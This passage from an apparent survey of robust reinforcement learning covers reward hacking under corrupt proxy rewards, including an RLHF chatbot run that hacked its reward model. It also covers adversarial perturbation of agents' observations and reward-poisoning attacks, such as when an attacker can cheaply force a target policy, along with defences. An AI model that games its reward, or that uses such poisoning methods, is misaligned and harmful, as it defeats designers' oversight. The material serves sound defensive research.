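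Chi-squared wasn't always better than KL. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on the states visited gave the best result, −10.24. For the chatbot, the two penalties gave similar medians, but chi-squared was more consistent. Another model compared the chatbots with the reference policy, and those trained with chi-squared won 52% to 54% of comparisons across the five seeds. The range with KL was 12% to 54%, because one run ended in reward hacking.

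The chatbot's "true" reward came from a larger reward model, not human judgement. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train directly on the larger model because they found that a chatbot could hack it too.

In the tomato garden, the agent with the occupancy penalty learned to garden better than the reference policy and didn't move into the bucket (which the paper calls a sprinkler). It also did better than an agent trained on the true reward, so that agent's score isn't the highest possible. But the researchers made the reference policy by training on the true reward and then replacing 10% of its actions with random ones. The experiment shows that an agent can use a corrupt reward to correct random mistakes in a competent policy. A designer without access to the true reward would have to get a competent policy some other way.

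The table also uses the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers chose using the true reward. Nobody could do this in practice, and the choice matters. In traffic, reducing the occupancy penalty to a quarter of its strength lowered the result from −1.15 thousand to −54 thousand. Even so, the occupancy penalty worked over a wider range of strengths than the penalty on action probabilities.

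### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply maximin to the same problem. Their agent considers every true reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the reference policy, and chooses the policy whose worst result across all of them is best. They worked out that worst case exactly. In standard deviations, the true gain is at least

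r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(D − g²).

Raising the proxy must have used g² of the divergence D, so only the remaining D − g² can do harm. The earlier bound allowed all of D to go into worthless changes. Correcting this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.375 to 0.46 in the example with r = 0.8, D = 1 and g = 0.9.

Both bounds are positive exactly when g exceeds √((1 − r²)D). The new bound guarantees a larger improvement for policies that already had a positive guarantee under the old one, but it doesn't rule out reward hacking for any additional policies. It can still change which policy the agent chooses.

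In tests across five environments, Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than ORPO achieved, as one would expect from a method trained on the worst case. Their agents also had higher and steadier average returns over a wide range of correlations, which is a more informative result. In a second version, they assume the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and waiting time. The worst-case reward is then a list of weights, so a designer can see which mistake in the reward would do the most damage.

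### Penalising only unfamiliar behaviour

A divergence penalty applies to every change in how the agent spends its time, even a shift towards good behaviour that the reference policy often shows. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) proposes a narrower penalty for language models. It lowers the estimated value of responses outside the range of behaviour in the training data and leaves other estimates unchanged, so the model can shift between familiar kinds of response without penalty. In the paper's experiments, this method did better than the alternatives at avoiding over-optimisation and at finding the best policy within the familiar range.

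In the garden, such an agent could spend all its time on something the reference gardener did only occasionally. This helps if that was using a sprinkler, but if it was standing under a bucket, protection depends on whether the reward model has learned that the bucket is worthless.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) deals with *best-of-N* sampling, where a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A response can be picked only if it is among the N samples, so best-of-N is at most N times as likely as the original model to produce it. The expected harm is therefore at most N times the original model's, the same limit as for a quantiliser with f = 1/N. This limit offers little protection when N is large. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the score of any response whose reward is uncertain, instead of keeping the choice close to the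 original model.

### The sprinkler that nobody tried

All these limits restrict good behaviour as much as bad. If one human gardener in 1,000 discovers that an unfamiliar cell is a sprinkler, a 0.1-quantiliser will use the sprinkler in at most 1% of episodes. An occupancy penalty has a similar effect, and the penalty for entering the cell is infinite if the reference policy never entered it.

The pandemic results may show this drawback. The reference policy in that experiment imitated a mix of strategies that governments had used and strategies written by hand. The agent with the chi-squared occupancy penalty achieved only 11% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward, compared with more than 80% in the traffic and diabetes experiments. Some of the shortfall must come from the proxy, since no agent can account for political consequences that its reward leaves out.

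A designer can reduce the loss by choosing a reference policy that tries more things. Suppose that outside the unfamiliar cell, the observed reward is accurate and averages 0.15 per step, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Inside the cell, the observed reward is 0.56. The true reward there is also 0.56 if the cell is a sprinkler, but 0 if it is a bucket.

| Reference policy's time in the cell | Correlation if sprinkler | Correlation if bucket | Proxy gain from staying in the cell |
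|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.983 | 13.5 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.17 | 8.0 |

In the first row, the two correlations are almost the same. A designer who can't rule out a correlation of 0.983 has to set a penalty of about 18 standard deviations for staying in the cell, which outweighs the gain of 13.5, so the agent keeps out even if the cell is a sprinkler. In the second row, the designer can easily tell the correlations apart by checking the true reward during a sample of the reference policy's visits. The penalty falls to zero if the cell is a sprinkler, and the agent uses it. If the cell is a bucket, the penalty of 9.8 exceeds the gain of 8.0, so the agent stays away. This check requires the reference policy to spend 1% of its time in what may be a bucket, and someone has to inspect the tomatoes.

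## Acting on state observations that may be false

Most of the methods so far deal with a false reward. Here the reward is correct but the agent's view of the state is not, as when mud covers the gardener's eyes. This can result from ordinary sensor error or from an attacker who alters the readings. The methods below mostly assume a known limit on how far a reading can be from the truth.

Suppose the agent is in a greenhouse corridor and has to turn left or right. Its sensor reads position 3, but the reading may be one off. The true reward for each turn is as follows:

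| Turn | At position 2 | At position 3 | At position 4 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Right | 0 | 6 | 9 | 0 |

An agent that trusts the reading turns right and expects 6. A pessimistic agent applies maximin to the three positions, so it turns left and loses 1 if the reading was true.

The agent can avoid that loss by using its earlier observations. If it read position 5 a moment ago and has since taken one step back, it was at 4, 5 or 6 and is now at 3, 4 or 5, which rules out position 2. The lowest reward for turning right is now 6, compared with 4 for turning left, so the pessimistic agent also turns right.

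Without that history, the value of caution depends on how often readings are false. If the agent must be at position 2 or 3, turning left earns more on average only when the chance that it is at position 2 is above one in six.

### The state-adversarial MDP

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this problem its standard form. A *state-adversarial MDP* is an ordinary MDP with one addition, a set B(s) of the readings that the agent might receive in each state s. In the corridor, B(3) contains positions 2, 3 and 4. An adversary, written ν, chooses the reading. At each step:

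1. The environment is in state s.
2. The adversary picks a reading ν(s) from B(s).
3. The agent sees only ν(s), and chooses an action a with probability π(a | ν(s)).
4. The reward and the next state depend on a and the true state s.

The adversary can represent a person or the worst error a sensor might make. It knows the policy and chooses the readings that harm it most, whereas in a partially observable MDP each state produces each reading with a fixed probability.

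For a fixed policy, finding the most harmful adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's actions are the readings it can show the agent, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. A designer can therefore measure how badly a given policy could do, at least in small environments, but finding the best policy is harder.

### Why the best policy may be random

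In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any randomized one. Zhang and colleagues show that this fails when an adversary controls the state observations. Their example has three states and two actions. One action earns a reward of 1 in the first state and 0 in the other two, and the other action does the reverse. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that always chooses the rewarded action earns a total discounted reward of 100.

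If the adversary can show any state as any other, it can make that policy choose the wrong action at every step and earn 0. A policy that flips a coin at every step doesn't use its observations, so false ones can't affect it, and it earns 50 from every state. Always choosing the action that is correct in the second and third states earns 100 from those two states but 0 from the first. Every other deterministic policy earns less than 50 from every state.

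Among policies that use only the current reading, none is best in this example. The agent can earn 100 from the second and third states only by always taking the same action, which earns nothing from the first. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for a different definition of "best" or allowing policies that use history. History can help in the corridor, for example, because earlier readings limit where the agent can be now.

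### Smoothing the policy

The coin-flipping policy is an extreme case of a more general result. Zhang and colleagues prove that the most an adversary can take from a policy is at most

α × (the largest change in action probabilities that a false reading can cause),

where α depends on the rewards and the discount factor. The bound is very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, α is about 19,800, while the highest possible return is 100. The bound is therefore informative only if a false reading shifts the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point.

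It still suggests a training method. For each state in a batch of experience, the algorithm searches the allowed readings for the one that would change the agent's behaviour most. It then adds a penalty, proportional to that change, to the ordinary training objective. For Q-learning, the penalty pushes the agent to rate the same action highest under every allowed reading as it does at the true state.

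Smoothing worked well against small changes to the images in Atari video games. An ordinary agent's score in Pong fell from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum, when the attacker could change each pixel by 1/255 of its range. The smoothed agent scored 21 with or without the attack. In BankHeist, smoothing lowered the score without an attack from 1,308 to 1,235 but raised the score under attack from 56 to 1,232. In Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, smoothing raised the score without an attack from 5,271 to 6,624 and the score under the strongest attack tested from 884 to 6,074. A Humanoid agent trained without smoothing, but attacked during half of its training, scored only 234 when it was not under attack.

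Smoothing has the weakness that it penalises any change of action between neighbouring positions, whether or not the change matters. In the corridor, turning the wrong way loses 5 at position 2 and only 1 at position 3, but the penalty does not depend on this difference.

### Training against a learned attacker

In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) describe a valley with two bridges, one short and narrow, the other longer and wider. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but an agent should take the wide one in fog. It will learn this only if training accounts for the consequences of its mistakes.

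*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), from some of the researchers behind the smoothing method, does this by alternating between two kinds of training:

1. Freeze the agent and train an attacker to choose the readings that lower the agent's long-run reward most.
2. Freeze the attacker and train the agent on the readings it produces.
3. Repeat.

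A learned attacker also gives a harder test than attacks built from simple rules. Nakanishi and colleagues tested a smoothed agent on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. The agent scored 4,323 without an attack, at least 4,097 against every rule-based attack, and only 281 against one learned attacker.

Alternating training needs about twice as much experience as ordinary training. It also works poorly with *off-policy* algorithms, which need less data because they reuse old experience, but which keep changing the agent while the attacker is still learning its weaknesses.

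Nakanishi and colleagues train the agent without a separate attacker. An attacker would gain whatever the agent loses, so the agent's own value estimates can be used to find readings that would hurt it. At each update, their algorithm finds such readings for states in its stored experience and trains the agent to act well on them. It also limits how far the imagined attacker can depart from random errors, which they think makes training more stable.

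The method needed 0.5 to 3 million steps of experience on four simulated robots, compared with 10 to 20 million for alternating training, but it was not always the most robust. On Walker2d, plain smoothing added to the same off-policy algorithm had a worst score of 5,180, against 4,981 for the better of the two new versions. On Ant, an older smoothed agent trained for 10 million steps had a worst score of 3,196, against 2,757 for the better new version after 3 million.

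### Pessimism with a list of possible states

The pessimistic corridor agent uses a simple form of the method that Sun and Zheng (2024) present in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. The agent learns Q(s, a), the value of each action in each *true* state, and keeps a list of the states it might be in. After each reading it does the following:

1. It removes every state from the list that is too far from the reading.
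2. For each action, it finds the lowest value across the remaining states.
3. It takes the action whose lowest value is highest.
4. It replaces the list with every state that this action could have led to.

Training uses the same rule. In ordinary Q-learning, the agent updates its estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Here it uses the action with the best worst case:

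R + γ × max over a′ of (min over m in M of Q(m, a′)),

where M is the list of possible next states. The agent needs to see true states during training, so it must train somewhere that nobody can alter its readings.

Sun and Zheng bound the gap between the value of this policy under attack and the best value possible with no attack. The pessimistic agent may plan for a state up to twice the error limit away from the true one, because the true state and the imagined state can lie on opposite sides of the reading, each as far from it as the limit allows. The bound therefore grows with the error limit and with how sharply rewards and transitions differ between neighbouring states. It guarantees little near a cliff edge, where a single step can greatly change the outcome.

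Listing the possible true states exactly is impractical when the state is a camera image. For games, Sun and Zheng use a diffusion model, a neural network that removes noise from images, to turn each altered frame into several plausible clean ones. The agent then chooses actions pessimistically across these frames. In Pong, with each pixel altered by up to 15/255, this agent scored at least 19.3, compared with about −21 for the ordinary and smoothed agents. On unaltered frames, it scored 19.9 instead of 21.

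The list and the pessimism contribute different amounts in different tasks. In a continuous gridworld under attack, pessimism without history scored −71, history without pessimism scored 46, and the two together scored 176. In Pong, cleaning the image alone scored 18.8, and adding pessimism raised the score by only half a point.

### Pessimism in learning and pessimism in acting

Sun and Zheng's agent is pessimistic both when it learns values and when it acts on them. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, asked which of the two protects the agent. If pessimistic learning protected it, the agent could train that way and then act in the ordinary way, which takes less computing.

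One agent learned with pessimistic updates, and another learned with ordinary updates from experience that a pessimistic agent had gathered under attack. Each set of learned values was then tested with both ways of acting. The main test was a five-by-five grid with gold worth 10, a bomb worth −10 and a loss of 1 for every step, up to 1,000 steps. An attacker could show the agent a neighbouring cell instead of its own. The table gives averages over 500 training runs. The last column uses each run's worst result across 21 trained attackers and no attack.

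| How the agent learned values | How it acts | No attack | Attackers trained against that way of acting | Worst of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | Trusts the reading | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Ordinary updates, attacked experience | Trusts the reading | 7 | −564 | −950 |
| Ordinary updates, attacked experience | Pessimistically | −732 | −611 | −848 |
| Pessimistic updates | Trusts the reading | −15 | −690 | −976 |
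| Pessimistic updates | Pessimistically | −687 | −435 | −744 |

Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from acting pessimistically. In the last column, switching to pessimistic action helped in 90% of runs with pessimistically learned values and 76% of the other runs. For agents that already acted pessimistically, pessimistic learning helped in 65% of runs. The results are less consistent for attackers trained against each rule. With ordinary updates, acting pessimistically slightly worsened the average, from −564 to −611.

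None of these agents did well on this grid. A score near −700 means the agent usually wandered until time ran out, and the fully pessimistic agent did this even when nobody was attacking it. In 268 of the 500 runs, it got its worst result with no attack. Its list held three or four cells on average, and on such a small grid some of them were often close to the bomb. The researchers suspect that an error of one cell is too large for a grid of this size, but they haven't tested a larger one.

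Two other environments support their conclusion better. In a continuous version of the grid, acting pessimistically raised the score under a search-based attack from −15.4 to 0.8 with pessimistically learned values, and from −17.0 to 1.9 with ordinary ones, though this comparison used only five training runs. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole for up to 500 steps, the team changed only how an ordinary trained agent acted. The agent then scored 500 under both random errors and a simple search for harmful readings, compared with about 300 when it acted as if its readings were correct.

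A designer may therefore be able to protect an existing agent without retraining it. But the list of possible states in these tests came from an exact model of the environment's dynamics, which a real designer may not have. Checking the list also made each CartPole decision about 34 times slower, though each one still took only about a thousandth of a second.

Sun and Zheng had left open whether a strong attacker could exploit the agent's beliefs. On the small grid, attackers could do so when they saw the agent's list. The fully pessimistic agent averaged −159 against attackers that could not see its list and −435 against attackers that could.

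### How often attacks must come for caution to pay

The corridor agent should turn left only if the dangerous error is likelier than one in six. The same calculation works for trained agents. If a robust agent scores lower without an attack and higher with one, it earns more on average once attacks affect a large enough share of episodes:

clean loss / (clean loss + gain under attack).

The table applies this to published scores. The attacked score is the agent's average under the most damaging attack tested, except on the small grid, where it is the average against attackers trained against that agent's policy. For the robots, the robust agent is the version of Nakanishi and colleagues' method that samples harmful readings more often than harmless ones.

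| Task | Study | Ordinary agent, clean / attacked | Robust agent, clean / attacked | Share of episodes attacked at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Sun and Zheng | 21 / −21 | 19.9 / 19.3 | 3% |
| Freeway | Sun and Zheng | 34 / 0 | 28.8 / 28.3 | 16% |
| Hopper | Nakanishi and colleagues | 3,199 / 2,979 | 3,228 / 2,986 | none needed |
| Walker2d | Nakanishi and colleagues | 5,866 / 337 | 5,604 / 4,981 | 5% |
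| HalfCheetah | Nakanishi and colleagues | 10,985 / −51 | 5,881 / 3,584 | 58% |
| Ant | Nakanishi and colleagues | 6,583 / −1,953 | 6,719 / 2,757 | none needed |
| Continuous grid | Venkatesh and colleagues | 4.1 / −20.8 | 3.7 / 1.3 | 2% |
| Five-by-five grid | Venkatesh and colleagues | 7 / −612 | −687 / −435 | 80% |

The amount of clean score (the score without attacks) lost by making an agent robust varies widely between tasks. In Pong, the loss is worth accepting even if attacks are rare. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot task, the robust agent loses nearly half of its clean score, so it is the better choice on average only if most episodes come under a severe attack. A designer who cares mainly about avoiding disasters might choose it even if attacks were much less common. On Hopper and Ant, the robust agents' gains in clean score are too small to mean much, but robustness did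 not visibly reduce the score.

These shares are rough because the studies tested different attacks and the game scores are averages over only ten episodes. They also depend on the designer knowing how often attacks will occur.

### Choosing among a few prepared policies

*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where the designer doesn't know in advance how observations will be corrupted. Its system prepares several policies before deployment, then learns which to use from the rewards it gets once deployed.

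In the corridor, suppose the agent is either at position 3 with a true reading, or at position 2 with a false reading of 3. Trusting the reading earns 6 or 0, and pessimism earns 5 either way. Neither policy is better in both cases, so both are worth keeping. A policy is *dominated* if some random mixture of the others does at least as well against every attack. Training tries to build a small set without dominated policies:

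1. Start with one trained policy.
2. Search for a new policy and an attack such that, under that attack, the new policy beats everything in the set by as much as possible.
3. Add the new policy, and repeat until the improvement is small or the set reaches a chosen size.

The attack in the second step need not be the worst one. Less cautious policies enter the set because they can have the largest advantage under a weak attack or no attack.

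During deployment, the system starts with equal weights and draws one policy at random for each episode. It then divides the episode's reward by the probability of drawing that policy and adds the result to the policy's running total. The division compensates for drawing some policies less often than others. Each policy's next weight grows exponentially with its total, so the system soon favours policies that have performed well.

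For K policies, T episodes and H steps per episode, with rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret per episode is at most

2H × √(K log K / T).

The guarantee limits regret against the best single policy *in the set*. With five policies and 800 episodes, the limit is about 20% of the highest possible return. In the experiments, the system did better than the guarantee might suggest and identified the best policy within 800 episodes.

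Restricting the comparison to a small set of policies is necessary because, as Liu and colleagues prove, no algorithm can efficiently guarantee low regret against every possible policy if the attacker can keep changing its behaviour. They also construct a problem with only two states and two actions in which getting close to the best possible result against every attack requires at least 2^H policies, where H is the number of steps. With ten steps, this means at least 1,024 policies.

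Their test problems needed far fewer. The table compares a set of five policies with WocaR-PPO, a strong method that trains a single policy using an estimate of its worst-case reward. "Attacked" is the lowest average score across four kinds of attack.

| Robot | WocaR-PPO, clean / attacked | Five policies, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 / 2,390 | 3,652 / 2,526 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,319 / 5,803 |
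| HalfCheetah | 6,032 / 4,269 | 7,095 / 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 / 3,164 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

The set of policies did better in both conditions on all four robots, and on Ant it also stayed ahead when attacks switched on and off. Three policies were enough to beat the single-policy methods under the strongest attack. Training took about twice as long, and the agent needs time to adapt, which is a serious drawback if the first attack could destroy the robot.

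The method also depends on accurate rewards during deployment. In the tomato garden, the same updates would favour whichever policy spent the most time under the bucket.

### Certified lower bounds

A high score under attack may only mean that nobody tried a stronger attack. In tests by Nakanishi and colleagues, WocaR-PPO's lowest score was 1,566 on HalfCheetah and −637 on Ant, compared with 4,269 and 3,164 in earlier tests. They trained new agents and used more attackers, and either change may have contributed to the lower scores. Whatever the cause, a designer can't treat the lowest score found so far as the worst possible.

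*Certification* aims to prove a minimum level of performance that holds under any attack within the limit. Zhang and colleagues could prove guarantees for individual actions. In Pong, they proved that no allowed change to the image would alter any action their smoothed agent took, but in RoadRunner they could prove this for only 47.5% of its actions. They considered a guarantee on total reward infeasible for most tasks, because one changed action can alter everything that follows.

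Later methods get such a guarantee by adding random noise to every observation before the agent acts. A small false shift in the observations then changes the overall distribution of noisy observations only slightly, which limits how far it can lower the expected return. These methods also add noise when nobody is attacking the agent, which may lower its return in that case.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend these guarantees to designers who dislike variable results. They replace the expected return with

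(1/β) × log E[exp(β × return)],

where β is negative. For small β, this is roughly the average return plus β/2 times its variance. Suppose a policy returns 10 or 0 with equal chance. At β = −0.1 it is worth about 3.8, while a policy that always returns 5 is worth 5.

Their limit applies to the whole episode, so an attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones. They relax the search for the worst attack into a convex problem, which a computer can solve reliably, and the solution gives a certified floor. Training with some aversion to risk generally raised this floor, especially when the attacker could make larger changes, but too much aversion lowered it because the policies became overly conservative.

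### False readings that look real

All these guarantees hold only up to the error limit, and a small limit on each pixel is a peculiar restriction. As Sun and Zheng point out, changes within that limit mostly produce images that the game could never display. Their diffusion model has learned what real frames look like, so it can remove these changes as noise.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers the opposite case, in which the corruption changes what an image depicts. According to Venkatesh and colleagues' summary, it shows that changes within the usual limits often fail to do this, and it uses a diffusion model to make changes that succeed. A defence that only removes noise can do little if the false image shows a situation that could really occur. Venkatesh and colleagues did not test on such images, so their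 scores are not evidence of protection against them.

The agent's history may still expose a false image. If the corridor agent was at position 3 or 4 and takes one step, a reading of 9 can't be right, even allowing for an error of one. But when no state fits both the history and the reading, the agent of Venkatesh and colleagues relies on the reading. This never mattered in the episodes they logged, because every attack stayed within the limit. Under a larger attack, the agent would rely on a reading that its history had ruled out. A designer could instead have the agent ignore the reading and keep its previous list of possible states, but the agent would then make mistakes if the conflict came from an error in its model of the environment.

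The view from under the bucket is also a realistic image, and it differs from the true view by far more than any small limit would allow. The agent's history shows that the plants were dry one step earlier and that it has not watered them. This rules out the new observation that they are watered only if the agent's model of the garden has no sprinklers.

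## Learning when a limited share of the data is false

A designer may not know how wrong a false reading could be, but may have good reason to think that false readings are rare. Robust statistics starts from that assumption. In its *contamination model*, an adversary replaces a share ε of the data with any values it chooses. In reinforcement learning, the false data can be rewards or reports of which state the agent reached next.

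Suppose a gardener can tend bed A, which gives a true reward of 0.6 each time, or bed B, which gives 0.5. A fault replaces 5% of the readings from B with 10. The plain average for B is then

0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.975,

so the agent prefers B. A *trimmed average* leaves out the highest and lowest readings, say a tenth at each end. All the remaining readings from B are 0.5, and the agent goes back to A. It would do the same if the false readings were a million instead of 10.

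If *every* reading from B is 1, trimming leaves only 1s and the agent stays with B. The same happens with the bucket and with any corrupt state in a corrupt reward MDP, because the corruption depends on where the agent is. The overall share of false data doesn't stay small either. An agent that spends 1% of its time under the bucket while exploring gets 1% false rewards, but once it prefers the bucket, most of its rewards are false.

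### How false readings hide among honest ones

Trimming worked perfectly for bed B because the true readings were all the same. Suppose instead that each bed yields a reward of either 1 or 0, with A yielding 1 in 60% of cases and B in 50%. Trimming can't remove a false 1 because it looks the same as a real one. If an adversary can turn 5% of B's readings into 1s, B averages 0.525, which is still below A. If it can also turn A's readings into 0s, the two beds look equally good once about 9% of each bed's readings are false. Beyond that point, no calculation on the readings can reliably show which bed is better.

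Rewards with no upper limit are harder still. The readings of 10 from bed B could be genuine if, say, one tomato in twenty wins a prize. B would then be worth 0.975, and an agent that trimmed the prizes would choose A and lose 0.375 each time. In general, if genuine rewards have a standard deviation of σ, a prize that occurs with probability ε can add about σ√ε to the average. With σ = 1 and ε = 1%, for example, a prize of 10 adds 0.1. An agent that can't tell such prizes from false readings has to accept an error of about σ√ε.

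### Policy gradients with false episodes

In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied an adversary that knows the environment and the learning algorithm, watches every step, and can then replace the reward and the next state. Its only limit is that it can interfere in at most a share ε of the training episodes. (These are a different Zhang and Chen from those who worked on the state-adversarial MDP.)

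They prove that for any algorithm there is an environment where, with a probability of at least 1/4, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at least

ε / (2(1 − γ)),

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and 1% of episodes false, this is 0.5 points out of a possible 100. As in the no-free-lunch proof, the agent can't tell two environments apart, here because the adversary can make each look like the other.

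An existing algorithm, *natural policy gradient*, turns out to have some protection already. In the version they analyse, it repeats three steps:

1. Run a batch of episodes and record the return that followed from various states and actions.
2. Fit a linear formula that predicts these returns from features of the state and action.
3. Make each action more likely the higher its predicted return.

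If false rewards have to lie between 0 and 1, a share ε of false episodes can raise the average squared error of the fit only by an amount proportional to ε. The typical error is then proportional to √ε. The policy's shortfall is at most of the order of

W × √(A × κ × ε / (1 − γ)³),

where A is the number of actions and W limits the size of the weights in the formula. κ measures how well the starting points used in training cover the situations that the best policy meets, and is 1 at best. The number of features doesn't appear directly, and the designer doesn't need to know ε.

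This bound shows how the error grows, but it gives a poor estimate of the error's size. W must be at least as large as the highest predicted return. With four actions, γ = 0.99 and κ = 1, the bound is therefore informative only if fewer than about one episode in four million is false, even if the omitted constants are no larger than 1.

To handle false rewards of any size, Zhang and colleagues replace the ordinary fit with a filtered one. The filter measures how strongly each data point pulls on the formula, finds the direction in which these pulls vary most, and drops points with extreme pulls in that direction. It then refits the formula and repeats the process until the variation is no longer suspiciously large. The resulting algorithm, *filtered policy gradient*, has a guarantee proportional to ε^(1/4). At ε = 1%, √ε is 0.1 and ε^(1/4) is 0.32, so allowing false rewards of any size weakens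 the guarantee considerably. Nobody had shown whether the gap between these guarantees and the lower limit could be closed.

The experiments were more encouraging than the bounds. On six simulated robots, an attacker reversed the sign of the rewards in 1% of episodes and multiplied them by up to 64. TRPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, failed completely on all six, and under a stronger attack it trained a running robot to run backwards. Filtered policy gradient did about as well with or without an attack as TRPO does on clean data, but it needs a lot of memory and computing time with large neural networks. On the hardest robot, TRPO worked without the filter when the multiplier was 4 or less, as the theory for bounded rewards would suggest. The filter also detected larger false rewards more easily.

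### Robust averages in Q-learning

Q-learning normally uses each reward once, as it arrives, so a single enormous false reward can ruin an estimate. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, have the agent keep all its past rewards. At each step, their algorithm does the following:

1. It adds the new reward to the list for that state and action.
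2. It splits the list in half, uses one half to set a lower and an upper cut-off, and averages the readings in the other half that fall between them.
3. It replaces this average with 0 if it is implausibly large, or if it is too early in training for the average to be reliable.
4. It makes an ordinary Q-learning update, with the average in place of the latest reward.

The third step is needed because a trimmed average is accurate only with high probability, and one extreme value could distort the estimates for other states.

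Here each reward is false with probability ε, independently of the others. The error in the agent's value estimates has one part that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps, as in ordinary Q-learning, and another that never disappears. The permanent part is proportional to

σ√ε / (λ(1 − γ)),

where σ now reflects both the size and the spread of honest rewards, and λ is the share of steps spent on the least-visited combination of state and action. The size of the false rewards has no effect. Maity and Mitra also prove that no algorithm can avoid an error proportional to σ√ε/(1 − γ), with σ here the standard deviation alone. If honest rewards have no noise, this limit is zero, and a simple median recovers them exactly as long as fewer than half are false.

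The designer has to supply ε or an upper limit on it, and the guarantee uses the supplied figure. If there are no false rewards and the designer sets ε to zero, the algorithm learns at the same rate as ordinary Q-learning. A designer who allows for 5% false rewards when there are none gets the weaker guarantee for 5%.

The factor λ makes the guarantee much worse than the lower limit. With 100 equally common combinations of state and action, it is 100 times worse. A follow-up paper, *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026), removes this factor. The agent collects a batch of experience, calculates a robust average for each combination, and then updates all its estimates at once.

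The follow-up also allows false reports of the next state. A false report leads the agent to use the value of a state it didn't reach. Since these values have a known maximum, the algorithm can cut off anything beyond it. The permanent error is proportional to the larger of

ε_next / (1 − γ)² and √ε_reward / (1 − γ),

leaving out factors for the size and noise of the rewards. If 1% of each are false, the two terms are equal at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99 the term for false next states is ten times larger. False next states do more damage over long horizons because they distort the agent's estimate of everything that follows.

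Removing λ depends on the false data arriving at random times, with the adversary choosing only their content. If the adversary could also choose the times, it could save its false readings for one rarely visited state. An adversary able to falsify 1% of all rewards could then falsify every reward from a state that the agent visits 1% of the time. The bucket concentrates false readings in one state in the same way, without an adversary. The proofs also assume that a fixed policy collects the data, so they don't cover an agent that learns to keep returning to a faulty state.

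In simulations with 100 states and false rewards of −1,000,000, ordinary Q-learning had very large errors, while the batch version settled near the correct values. The test was easy in one respect, since γ was only 0.5. One set of runs had 20% false data. The published formula for the cut-offs works only below about 8%, so those runs must have used another rule.

### When a few false rewards control the agent

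An attacker who can choose when to falsify rewards may need to falsify very few. To make the agent adopt a target policy, the attacker can lower the reward whenever the agent departs from that policy and leave the other rewards alone. An ordinary learner gradually stops trying the alternatives, so false rewards become a tiny share of the total, even though every reward the agent sees for the alternatives is false. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by starting training episodes from a broad mix of states and actions, so the agent keeps collecting new evidence about the alternatives.

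Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, worked out when such an attack is cheap, meaning that its total cost grows more slowly than the number of episodes. They study *linear* MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features. The attacker looks for false reward weights that meet three conditions:

- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action looks better than every other action by at least some margin.
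- The rewards for target actions stay as they were.
- The weights stay within a size limit.

A computer can find the largest possible margin efficiently. If it is above zero, an attack can succeed with little corruption. Otherwise, no such attack exists, even against a standard algorithm with no defences.

An environment can resist some attacks. Suppose an agent chooses between one, two and three litres of water, and assumes that reward rises or falls in a straight line with the amount. An attacker can make one litre look best by making the line slope down, or three litres by making it slope up, but can't make two litres look best, because a straight line never peaks in the middle. For the same reason, the agent couldn't learn that two litres was best even if it were. The result also concerns only one target policy at a time, so an attacker who can't promote two litres may still do damage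 by promoting three.

To test the prediction, the researchers trained networks to represent three simulated control tasks in linear form, then attacked the learners for up to 20,000 episodes. The attacker got the behaviour it wanted in 97% to 100% of the cases where the calculation predicted success, and failed in 88% to 93% of the cases where the calculation predicted failure. The same task could be vulnerable in one training run and robust in another, because the networks learned different features. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee applies to the learned representation and may not hold for the original task.

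### Working backwards from the attack

A defender can also take advantage of an attacker that changes no more than it needs to. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic assume that the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards that puts its target policy ahead of every other policy by a certain margin. They set no limit on the size of that change.

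The policy that looks best after such an attack must be the attacker's target. Any action the attacker had to make look worse will trail the target by exactly the margin, since a larger change would be wasteful. These actions may be much better than they look, but the attacker had no reason to alter the others. The defence considers every true reward function that would have led to the observed one and applies maximin to them.

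The researchers illustrate this with a chain of four states. The table gives the average discounted reward per step, first if there was an attack and then if the observed rewards were true.

| Policy | Rewards poisoned | Observed rewards true |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the original rewards | 0.34 | −0.03 |
| Best for the observed rewards | −0.42 | 0.11 |
| Defence | 0.03 | 0.03 |

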